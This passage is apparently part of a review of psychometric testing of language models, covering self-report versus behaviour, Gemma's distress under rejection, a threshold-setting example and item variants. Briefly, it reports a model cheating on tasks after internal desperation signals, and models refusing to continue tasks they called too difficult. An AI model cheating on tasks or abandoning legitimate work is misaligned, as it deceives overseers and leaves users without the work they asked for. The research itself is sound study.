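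The individual rows are much less certain than the average. For verbosity, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to confirm a true correlation of 0.40. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

Contreras concludes that the gap comes from self-report, not from human vocabulary, but acknowledges that some of it may come from the difference between filling in a form and chatting. Items that presented the same habits as short scenarios with four options ranked the models in an order unrelated to that from the agree-or-disagree items (a correlation of −0.07). Even if the format explains some of the gap, the problem remains for anyone who wants to set a cutoff on a form.

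Self-reports and behaviour can still differ when the behavioural test is written from the questionnaire's own statements. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned statements about four traits into concrete situations and compared 25 models' agreement with the statements to their choices in the situations. A model can reasonably endorse considering other people's views and still advise against it when a view is harmful, so the study used people's answers to establish which choice fitted each situation. Even so, self-reports often failed to predict how the models ranked in their choices.

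For some traits, models that score higher on a test show less of the matching behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established scales of sexism, racism and moral values. They compared the sexism scores with the wording of the models' reference letters for men and women, the racism scores with the neighbourhoods the models recommended to black and white users, and the morality scores with the models' advice on everyday dilemmas. One model couldn't follow the task instructions, so the comparison covered 16.

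The scales correlated with each other much as they do in people. Sexism and racism scores, for example, correlated at 0.47. But the correlations between scores and behaviour were either weakly positive or negative, and the negative ones for sexism and racism ranged from weak to strong. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but still filled reference letters for women with words about warmth and community. A company that used the sexism scale to screen models could therefore approve some that wrote the most biased letters. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or black people trigger safeguards that a request for a letter doesn't.

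*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* ranked ten values and the Big Five traits within each of eight open-weight models in two ways. One ranking came from questionnaires, and the other came from the probabilities each model assigned to 520 prepared replies to 104 real requests for help or advice. Each reply had known links to values and traits. Two questionnaires on the same values ranked them similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, and two personality questionnaires agreed at 0.77. The questionnaire rankings agreed much less with the rankings from reply probabilities, with average correlations of 0.28 and 0.31 for values and 0.11 and 0.26 for personality. A correlation over five traits is very noisy for any one model, but the gap held across the group.

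### Asking about the behaviour itself

The most favourable results come from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *The Personality Illusion* by some of the same researchers. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* replaced questions about broad traits with questions about specific actions. In a card game, for instance, the model rated whether it intended to turn over cards carefully, rather than whether it was cautious in general. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

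Eleven models answered the questions and then did the task in the same conversation, under 54 combinations of settings, prompts and questionnaire versions. Within each model, the correlation between stated intention and behaviour averaged 0.40 over three tasks, which tested risk-taking, honesty about confidence, and sycophancy (giving in to other people's wrong answers). The correlation between Big Five scores and behaviour on the same tasks was at most 0.07.

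The correlation was −0.59 on a fourth task, which tested stereotyped associations. Models that stated a firmer intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this reversal because it also occurs in people who try hard to suppress a bias. Including this task lowers the overall average correlation to 0.25.

However, when a model has just stated an intention, it generates its next choice from text that contains the statement, so the questions may have shaped the behaviour they were meant to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues did find that asking models to evaluate a way of acting made them more likely to act that way. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the models' answers were still related to their behaviour for stereotyped associations and honesty, but not for sycophancy. The models' sycophantic behaviour was inconsistent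 from one conversation to the next, so no questionnaire could have predicted it. Assigning a detailed persona made the models' self-reports more consistent but didn't make their behaviour match.

The direction of the correlation also differed between models. On the honesty task, the average correlation within one conversation was 0.67, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was −0.73. A single threshold couldn't work for both, because an answer that was reassuring from one model would be a warning from another.

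Specific questions can predict a model's behaviour when the answers are still in the conversation, and sometimes when they aren't. General questions mostly don't, so these results conflict less than they seem to. The GAD-7 resembles the general questions because its items cover worry and restlessness rather than any task.

### Whether the behavioural measures are sound

A low correlation can also come from a poor measure of behaviour. The prepared replies in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* are the best-supported measure. When 681 people rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking, their questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with. However, the study measured the probability of fixed replies, and a model writing freely might write something else.

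Contreras checked judge models against people. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with those of people who read replies from the same set. A researcher who relied on the judges alone would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. However, the study's 20 requests are a small sample of what models do.

Jung and colleagues used tasks that resemble real uses, but they tested each trait with only one kind of task, and counting words in a letter is a narrow measure of sexism. Kocielnik and colleagues adapted laboratory tasks from research on people, so their tasks, like the questionnaires, may not measure in a model what they measure in people.

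### Rejecting a model's answers

A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot becomes distressed in use can put it under pressure instead of giving it a questionnaire. In *Gemma Needs Help* (March 2026), Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders gave nine models tasks and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. The tasks included number puzzles with no solution, simple questions such as the capital of France, and requests from real users. The conversations ran for three, five or eight turns. Most rejections were neutral, but in one set of puzzles they were angry, disappointed or sarcastic.

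Claude Sonnet 4 found the most negative expression in each of about 4,000 responses per model and scored it from 0 to 10. A 1 or 2 means slight negative emotion, 5 or 6 strong emotion, and 9 or 10 extreme emotion. The instructions required explicitly frustrated, angry or distressed language, so making many attempts did not count as negative emotion.

Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, reacted most. In the eight-turn puzzles, more than 70% of conversations with the 27-billion-parameter version scored 5 or higher, and its average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Google's Gemini models also showed raised levels. In every other family, the rate was below 1%. The highest score each model received was:

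| Model | Eight-turn puzzles | Real user requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 4 | 5 |

The rates are better evidence than these maxima, each of which depends on a single response. Claude's 6 appears beside an excerpt of plain arithmetic, so the judge may have made a mistake. GPT-5-mini rescored 260 responses and came within one point of the judge on 78% of them. That is good agreement, but it wouldn't reveal an error both models share.

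In control experiments, scores stayed flat when the user's replies were neutral, such as "Continue", so being stuck on a puzzle was not enough to raise them. Gemma's own earlier answers added to its distress. When the researchers hid those answers from it but kept the rejections, about 14% of responses scored 5 or higher by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% in the full conversation.

Soligo and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Before this training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress. The training increased expressed distress in Gemma and reduced it in the other two.

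They retrained the model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The training data was 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to number puzzles. Training on calm answers alone had failed. With the pairs, the share of responses scoring 5 or higher fell from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including those without puzzles, and scores on mathematics and reasoning didn't drop. The retraining was better at preventing spirals than at stopping them. When the retrained model had to continue an already distraught answer, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or higher.

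The threshold of 5 is where the scale's wording begins to describe "strong" emotion. A developer who objects to such text in a product can use the threshold without further justification. But Soligo and colleagues mostly observed self-deprecation, with a few refusals to continue, so the threshold doesn't yet predict lost work or abandoned users.

### Interviews, probes and a psychiatrist

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, combines several kinds of evidence about one model. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. In the welfare section, Anthropic looks for signs of distress but says it doesn't know whether the model has any experiences.

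Claude Opus 4.6 questioned the new model about 17 aspects of its situation, such as its lack of long-term memory, in about 50 automated interviews on each. The model rated its feelings as mildly negative in 43.2% of answers, neutral in 20.9% and mildly positive in 33.8%. In 83% of the interviews, it raised the concern that training had made its self-reports unreliable. These interviews can show how the model describes itself and how steady that description is. Leading questions swayed it less than they swayed earlier Claude models.

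Researchers also measured the model's internal activity with emotion probes. They recorded the patterns that appeared as the model processed stories about, say, a desperate character, and then looked for the same patterns elsewhere. On 450 questions about the model's situation, the probe readings had correlations of 0.18 to 0.46 with the emotion that a judge model found in the answers. A probe can pick up something that the text doesn't express. But it responds to the emotion of any character, including the user, and Anthropic doesn't treat it as evidence for or against experience.

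The observations of task failure come closest to behavioural anchoring. In one case, a broken tool returned nothing through 847 attempts, and the model's pattern for desperation gradually strengthened. In other cases, such patterns rose before the model cheated on a task. Anthropic also reports that artificially strengthening emotion patterns can change what a model does, so the link is probably more than coincidence. But to set a threshold, a tester would also need to know how often the same reading came before honest work, which a few striking cases can't show.

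Monitoring for expressed negative emotion also missed cases, reported by several users inside Anthropic, in which the model declared a task too difficult and refused to continue. Counting abandoned tasks directly is therefore a better way to track them.

Anthropic writes in its summary that the model's self-reports tend to correlate well with its behaviour. In an outside assessment printed in the same document, however, Eleos AI Research found that the model was consistent about which tasks it preferred, but that among harmless tasks its stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices. The model said it preferred creative and complex tasks, but didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

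A clinical psychiatrist spent about 20 hours in sessions with an early version of the model, using a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and conflicts. The psychiatrist described a "relatively healthy neurotic organization" with exaggerated worry and a compulsion to be useful. The psychiatrist also wrote 400 emotionally charged prompts to provoke psychological defences such as denial, along with 75 control prompts. A Claude model scored the replies and found defences in 2% of them, compared with 15% of Claude Opus 4's replies.

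An experienced clinician may notice patterns in long conversations that don't show up on a questionnaire. But neurotic organisation and psychological defences, like the GAD-7's bands, are categories from work with human patients, and nobody has validated them on models. Like any interview with a model, the assessment can't replace the missing diagnosis. It does include testable predictions, for example that the model will be mildly rigid with users and that suppressed distress may make it less adaptable.

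### Setting a threshold from the costs of error

An anchored threshold starts from an outcome that matters in its own right. Suppose a company supplies one chatbot to many businesses, each of which adds its own system prompt. The company worries that some of these configurations give up on solvable tasks after a user rejects an answer, so it decides that a configuration fails if this happens more than 5% of the time. "Describes itself as overwhelmed" would be a poor outcome to use because it is another self-report.

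Next, the company samples tasks from its customers' real work and writes several wordings of each. It gives the GAD-7 in separate conversations so the questions can't influence the tasks. Whoever scores the tasks doesn't see the questionnaire totals or the names of the configurations. If a judge model does the scoring, people check a sample of its scores.

The company then estimates how failure relates to the total, and tests the estimate on configurations and kinds of task that it held back. Holding back a few repeated runs would not be enough, because runs under one prompt share that prompt's peculiarities. These invented results cover 1,000 held-back configurations:

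| GAD-7 total | Configurations | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 3–5 | 250 | 15 | 6% |
| 6–9 | 150 | 24 | 16% |
| 10–21 | 100 | 35 | 35% |

Where to put the cutoff depends on what each mistake costs. The company can review a configuration before release. A needless review is a false alarm, and releasing a configuration that fails is a miss. Suppose a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. If the predicted probability of failure is p, skipping the review costs 9 × p on average, and doing it costs 1 × (1 − p). The review is worthwhile when

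9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.10

In general, action is worthwhile when the probability exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The third row is the first above 10%, so the cutoff is 6. Reviewing every configuration that scores 6 or more produces 191 needless reviews and 25 misses. Since each miss counts as nine needless reviews, that is the equivalent of 191 + 9 × 25 = 416 needless reviews. The equivalent figure would be 516 with a cutoff of 3, 506 with the human cutoff of 10, and 756 with no reviews, because all 84 failures would be missed. Sensitivity and specificity can now be calculated too, at 70% and 79%, but they measure how well the total score detects abandoned tasks, not anxiety.

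If both mistakes are equally bad, the company should review a configuration only when its chance of failing is above 50%. No row reaches that, so the company would review nothing. There is also no cutoff if self-report is unrelated to behaviour. About 8.4% of configurations in each row would then fail, which is below the 10% threshold, so the questionnaire would save nothing. Correlations like those in Contreras's study make this a realistic possibility.

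The figures in the rows are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 16% runs from about 11% to 23%, and it would be wider if many of the businesses had copied the same system prompt.

The company had to run the tasks to find this cutoff, so the questionnaire saves work only if the relation between scores and behaviour holds for later configurations that receive the questionnaire alone. An update to the chatbot could weaken or reverse that relation, so the company needs to run at least a small set of tasks on each new version. When tasks are easy to run and score, testing the behaviour directly is simpler and more accurate.

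### Response bias in tasks

Behavioural tasks can also show response bias, which Meyer and colleagues found in choice tasks such as lotteries. A model that favours the first option will look cautious in any game that lists the cautious option first. A bias that affects both the questionnaire and the task could create a correlation between them, which a company might mistake for a successful anchor.

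This is a serious problem for tasks that stand in for something else. A chatbot's play in a card game, for example, matters only as a sign of how it handles risk elsewhere. A tester who uses such a task should vary the order of the options and count refusals separately. The bias matters less when the behavior being measured is important in itself. If a chatbot drops a customer's task out of a habit unrelated to the task's content, the customer has still lost the work, and the company wants to predict that habit too.

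When an outcome has no fixed options, the result depends on the scorer instead. In Contreras's study, the judge models' ratings of verbosity followed the length of the reply closely (0.87), while people's ratings followed it much less closely (0.44). Comparing model ratings with human ratings can expose this kind of bias, and simply counting completed tasks largely avoids it.

### What it would take to call the outcome anxiety

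The company in the example can use its cutoff without knowing why some configurations give up. Calling those configurations anxious is a further claim. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose three criteria for claiming that a state produced in a machine corresponds to a human psychiatric process.

Their cause criterion requires a comparison with an identical copy of the model that did not have the experience. The study must also show a change in what the model can do or tends to do, not just in its questionnaire score, and record whether the change lasts into a new conversation. The alternatives criterion requires researchers to rule out explanations that involve no human process, such as response style, a biased scorer, or a character the model learned from text. The correspondence criterion requires a named theory of the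 human process and an experiment for which that theory and its rivals predict different results.

Schulz and Scheuber think the most important alternative explanation is that a language model can produce the expected answers by continuing the text, because human writing already describes how people feel after a trauma. To test this, they ask models from other developers to forecast the result. If the forecasts are right, the experiment can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from text continuation.

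They applied the test to the study by Ben-Zion and colleagues in which GPT-4's anxiety score rose after traumatic stories and fell after relaxation exercises. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes. That doesn't prove GPT-4 lacked an anxious state, because a model that had one would give the same answers.

Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or produce comparable states in them. Eleven fully met the cause criterion. No study of a machine trained on text had tested and excluded the continuation explanation. Three studies had tested a theory against its rivals, but none did so conclusively. Two language models coded the studies and agreed on the overall classification of 41.

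By these criteria, the experiment on Gemma is stronger evidence than most questionnaire studies. It includes conversations with neutral replies for comparison, and the distress appears during a task. Human writing often shows people despairing after repeated failure, so a model could show distress by continuing that pattern. This doesn't easily explain why Gemma reacted so much more than Qwen and OLMo to the same rejections. Google's training may have strengthened a self-deprecating character that Gemma had learned from human writing. Researchers could test this by finding and removing the internal features that represent the character, then checking whether the distress remains.

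## Changing the items to see whether the score survives

The third proposed replacement for human cutoffs is to change items and compare the new answers with the old, which tests whether a score depends on the items' content. If the model responds to content, some changes should alter its answer and others should not. A version designed to expose answers that don't depend on content is called an adversarial item variant. For example, a chatbot that reports trouble relaxing on more than half the days should report difficulty unwinding about as often, and it shouldn't also report that it relaxes easily on most days.

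### What each change isolates

Each kind of change can be tried on the GAD-7 item "Trouble relaxing":

| Change | Example | Expected answer if content matters | What another answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed meaning | "Finding it easy to relax" | Moves towards the other end of the scale | A habit of giving high or low answers |
| Reversed answer scale | Same words, with "nearly every day" listed first | Same option in its new place | A preference for a place in the list |
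| Paraphrase | "Difficulty unwinding" | Same | Dependence on particular words |
| New item, same content | "Staying tense when nothing needs doing" | About the same | Recall of the published item |
| Hidden purpose | "Rechecking a finished answer several times" | Similar, if the behaviour goes with tension | An answer chosen to suit what the test measures |
| Item that can't apply | "Poor appetite" | "Not at all", or no answer | A human character |
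| Matched item with no clinical content | "Getting questions about stamps" | Whatever is true | A general preference for one answer |

Paraphrasing alone is a weak test, because a model that always picks the third option will give the same answer to every paraphrase.

Reversing the scale helps only if the tester does it on some items and not others. When Meyer and colleagues reversed it on all of them, models' answers still looked consistent mainly on scales with few reverse-keyed items. With every item reversed, a preference for the last option lowers all the scores instead of raising them, so they still move together. Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the scale on half the items, which is untested. This would separate the preference from the content, just as reverse-keyed items separate a habit of agreeing from the content. If the average is 2.0 in the usual order and 1.2 in the reversed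 order, the preference adds 0.4 points and the score without it is 1.6.

The GAD-7's seven items can't be split evenly, and some describe more severe symptoms than others. A tester should therefore make two forms, with each item's answer options in the usual order on one and reversed on the other. Even then, the method detects only a preference for position, so it would miss a model that favours the words "several days" wherever they appear.

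Items that can't apply to a model have to be read differently. A chatbot has no appetite, so "not at all" is a reasonable answer to "Poor appetite" and reveals little. An answer of "nearly every day" is more informative, because it must describe a character with a body. The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire asks about both sleep and appetite, and the GAD-7 asks about being too restless to sit still. To decide which items belong in this group, a tester could have raters score how much each item depends on human circumstances separately from how much it concerns inner life, as Plisiecki and colleagues did. "Poor appetite" clearly belongs in the group, but it is disputed whether "Feeling afraid", which is mainly about inner life, can apply to a model.

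### Familiarity with published questionnaires

Han and colleagues found that models can usually tell which trait a published item measures. They also tested whether 21 models knew the items' wording by giving each model only a questionnaire's name and an item's number and asking it to produce the item. The replies had an average similarity in meaning of 0.31 to the real items, where 1 is a perfect match. A general definition of the trait would have scored 0.32, so the average gives no sign that models remember individual items.

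The newest models did much better than the average. GPT-5 scored 0.56 overall and 0.67 on a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. When the researchers hid the most important word of each item, GPT-5 restored it 79% of the time, compared with 39% for the average model. Some of those words are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, and no model is known to be free of exposure to the items, so there is no clean baseline for how often a model would restore the words by guessing alone. GPT-5 also got the scoring rules almost entirely right, including which items to reverse.

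Larger models were generally more familiar with the four questionnaires, and models were generally more familiar with the two most cited ones. Han and colleagues didn't test the GAD-7, but it is widely used, and the chatbots in the PsAIch interviews named it whenever the researchers asked. A tester should assume that current models know it.

A model can know a questionnaire without answering it from memory. Han and colleagues measured what the models knew and left the effect of that knowledge on ordinary scores to later work. Newly written items can help measure that effect. If a chatbot scores 14 on the published GAD-7 and the equivalent of 3 on new items about the same symptoms, something about the published wording is producing the difference. If the two scores agree, the chatbot probably wasn't relying on memory of the exact wording, though it may still have recognised an anxiety test.

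### Hiding what the items measure

Recognising what a test is for is enough to distort the answers, even if the respondent has never seen the items. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* examined this in eight open-weight models. On the Big Five questionnaire, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's item scores, compared with about 9% when the researchers assigned items to traits at random. This pattern, which looks like evidence of stable traits, disappeared when the researchers scored the probabilities of replies to real requests, where the models could hardly detect a connection to a trait.

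The researchers then rewrote 84 items on personality and values to make their purpose less obvious. For instance, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the personality items, the share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, and it fell in all eight models. On the values items, it fell from 53% to 43%, but it fell in only five of the eight models, which could be chance.

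Transparent wording therefore seems to account for some of the apparent consistency, at least for personality. But asking about a specific behaviour may also measure a trait less reliably than naming the trait, which would weaken the pattern in people too. Comparing people's answers to the old and new items would show how much of the drop is unique to models. The new personality items also didn't fully hide their purpose, since models' accuracy at recognising the trait, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.85 to 0.68.

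GAD-7 items are at least as transparent, since "Feeling nervous, anxious or on edge" names the condition. A less obvious version would have to describe something a tense chatbot might do, without making it sound like a fault. Contreras found that models uniformly disagree with items that involve admitting to doing something "unnecessarily", and instead wrote items such as "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable". Replacing the statement with a situation makes the purpose even less obvious but can change what the item measures. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, models agreed that one should think before acting, but often recommended impulsive actions when given a situation.

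### Two designs from research on values

Studies of political and cultural values have used these methods. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) combined changed items with open-ended answers. It used 89 political statements from the World Values Survey and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase and a political opposite of each statement, and one of the researchers checked them all. The researchers tested all three versions with ten different openings, including "Please give your opinion on the provided statement" and no opening at all. Eleven models answered every combination three times, which gave 88,110 responses.

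Only one opening asked for a rating from 1 to 5. For the rest, the models wrote freely, and a trained classifier labelled each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The researchers kept only the labels in which the classifier was at least 90% confident. This made the labels accurate but discarded about a third of the data, probably including many hedged answers.

The political score uses the same logic as reverse keying. For left-wing and right-wing statements separately, the researchers subtracted the share of disagreement from the share of agreement. The final score is

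(result for right-wing statements − result for left-wing statements) / 2

A model that agrees with everything gets 1 on both sides and a final score of 0. Models trained to follow instructions leaned left under every opening, though by varying amounts. Models without that training could change sides. One version of Llama 2 leaned moderately left when asked for its opinion and strongly right when asked to "please respond". These models are old, but the example shows that a change can alter a model's exact score without changing which way it leans.

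*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) instead uses new items, 224 short scenarios that each offer two reasonable options reflecting opposite values, such as obedience and personal freedom. The scenarios cover every combination of seven themes, eight aspects of values and four roles for the model (giving advice, acting by itself, choosing for someone and judging another person's behaviour). A model's score is the share of its answers on the freer or more secular side. Twenty models answered each scenario at least 30 times, and eleven of them also answered in Russian and at a second temperature.

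The average score was 57% when models acted by themselves and 80% when they judged someone else. The same share of the GAD-7's range would be 4.7 points, almost a whole severity band. Some of the gap may come from the scenarios, which differ by role. The models' order changed less. Agreement between the rankings across roles was 0.74 for obedience versus freedom and 0.51 for religious versus secular values, on a measure where 1 means identical rankings and four random rankings would average 0.25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both value pairs, but models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places. Changing the language or temperature affected the order much less.

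Didenko and colleagues conclude that the models' rankings hold but their score levels do not. The rankings may be enough to compare the most extreme models, but a clinical cutoff depends on the score level.

*GYROval* also shows why rewording the items should be combined with reversing the order of the options. The benchmark used one prompt template and always listed the options in the same order. A word-based check could identify which option raises the score in 141 scenarios, and that option came second in 129 of them. A model that always chose the second option would score 91% on those scenarios without reading them. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but its sample size and results are missing from the records. The researchers plan to repeat the test with both orders.

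### Deciding in advance when to reject a score

With this many versions, a tester who sees the results before setting the rules can nearly always find a reason to keep a score. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, avoided this by setting their rules beforehand. They gave 35 configurations of open-weight models 5,144 situations from four collections. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between two responses presented in both orders, and wrote their own answers.

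A result counted only if every collection had at least 80% usable answers and 80 usable situations. To count as general, it also had to point the same way in at least three collections and never reverse when the researchers left out any one collection. Ratings predicted choices under these rules in 10 configurations. Seven others had usable data but failed a rule. Another 18 lacked usable data, and the researchers treated their results as missing instead of scoring them as zero. No configuration had enough usable data to show that ratings and free answers expressed the same values, so the researchers didn't combine them into one profile.

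A rule for symptom scales must also allow for random variation. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models Russian versions of eleven questionnaires, including the GAD-7, with repeated runs at several temperatures. Anxiety and depression scores varied most, while scores on two personality questionnaires hardly changed. The researchers compare this with people, whose symptoms are less stable than their personalities. But people's symptoms change over weeks or months as their lives change, while the variation here came from repeated runs of the same models. The researchers also measured variation by dividing the standard deviation by the mean, which makes low scores look unstable. A standard deviation of 0.5 is 50% of a mean of 1 but 5% of a mean of 10. Even so, a tester should plan more runs for a symptom scale than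 for a personality questionnaire.

### An example with three items

Suppose a chatbot averages 2 points per item on the GAD-7, for a total of 14. To check the score, a tester chooses three items and prepares four variants of each:

| Version | Relaxing | Worry | Irritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Trouble relaxing | Worrying too much about different things | Becoming easily annoyed or irritable |
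| Reversed meaning | Finding it easy to relax | Feeling free of worries | Staying patient |
| Reversed scale | Published words, options in reverse | Published words, options in reverse | Published words, options in reverse |
| New item | Staying tense when nothing needs doing | Thinking of one thing after another that could go wrong | Snapping at small mistakes |
| No clinical content | Getting questions about stamps | Getting questions about canals | Getting questions about knitting |

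The GAD-7 asks how often problems have "bothered" the respondent, which doesn't suit a reversed item such as finding it easy to relax. The tester therefore has to ask how often each thing has happened, and should check that this change alone doesn't alter the scores on the published items. The tester gives each version in a separate conversation so the chatbot can't make its answers match. The conversation before the items stays the same as in the original test, with no questions about stamps, canals or knitting.

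An answer of "not at all" scores 0 and "nearly every day" scores 3, wherever they appear in the list. These are the average answers to expect if a single cause produced the original 2:

| Cause | Published | Reversed meaning | Reversed scale | New item | No clinical content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Acquiescence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Preference for the third place in the list | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
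| Recall | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Acquiescence here means a tendency to report that anything asked about happens often. The recall row assumes that the chatbot has learned a typical patient's answers to the published items and otherwise describes itself as calm. Real answers will often have several causes.

Before running the test, the tester writes down this rule:

- If any version has fewer than 80% usable answers, the score is unmeasured.
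- The average for the published items must be within 0.5 points of the averages for the reversed-scale items, the new items, and the reversed-meaning items after subtracting the last from 3.
- The average for the items with no clinical content must be below 0.5.
- Each 95% confidence interval must lie entirely within its limit. Otherwise, the tester rejects the score.

The limit of 0.5 is a judgement. It corresponds to 3.5 points on the full GAD-7, which is less than the width of a severity band. The last condition prevents a score from passing by luck in a small, noisy test. Five runs give 15 answers per version. If answers to each item have a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between two versions has a margin of error of about 0.57, which is more than the limit, so no score could pass. With 20 runs, the margin is about 0.29, so a score passes if the observed difference is no more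 than about 0.2.

Of the four patterns, only the content pattern passes. The items about stamps, canals and knitting are needed to detect a respondent who answers at random. That respondent averages 1.5 on every version, including the reversed items after rescoring, and so would pass every other comparison.

The rule also applies to low scores. A chatbot that always picks the first option scores 0 on the published items and 3 when the scale is reversed, so the tester would reject the score of 0.

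A score that survives changes to the items shows that the chatbot answered consistently, but not that it has a disorder. A chatbot playing an anxious patient would pass the same check. An item such as "poor appetite" might expose the role-play if the character is human, but not if it is an anxious machine. The same chatbot could also score near 13 after a warm interview and near 0 after a neutral one, and both scores would pass because each is consistent within its own setting.

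### What changing the items costs

The published cutoff of 10 doesn't apply to changed items such as "Staying tense when nothing needs doing", because nobody has compared scores on them with diagnostic interviews. A tester can use the new items to check the original total but can't add up their scores and compare the sum with the cutoff.

A paraphrase can also change how severe a symptom sounds. "Being unable to relax" sounds worse than "Trouble relaxing", so an equally anxious person would report it less often. In the earlier invented example of item response theory, a person one standard deviation above average in anxiety averaged 7.3 on the GAD-7. If new wording made every item harder to endorse by half a standard deviation, the same person would average 4.5 and fall below the mild band. That is a drop of 0.4 per item, nearly enough to break the tester's rule even though the person had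 answered properly.

Rewording can also add noise. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which restoring a survey's original wording reduced the noise-to-signal ratio of its least stable item from 1.45 to 0.95.

Testing the variants on people would address the missing validation and the changes in severity. Several hundred people could answer the published and changed items in random order. If they scored lower on a paraphrase, it would be more severe than the original, and the tester could rewrite it before giving it to a model. If people who reported more trouble relaxing didn't also report more tension on the new item, the two items would not have the same content. A cutoff for a whole changed questionnaire would still apply only to people. To set one, researchers would have to compare the questionnaire with diagnostic interviews again, or use people who answered both forms to find the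 total that corresponds to 10 on the published form.

New items also lose some of their value once researchers publish them, because later models may learn them. A tester can keep some items private and release them after use, but until then other researchers can't check them.

People's answers can't show whether a model misreads negation. Meyer and colleagues found that negation didn't explain the bias in their panel, but a particular model may still misread "I have not had trouble relaxing". The simplest precaution is to write "Finding it easy to relax" instead. If an item needs a "not", the tester can first give the model negated statements with known answers, such as "Paris is not in France", using either the questionnaire's answer scale or a simple agree-or-disagree scale.
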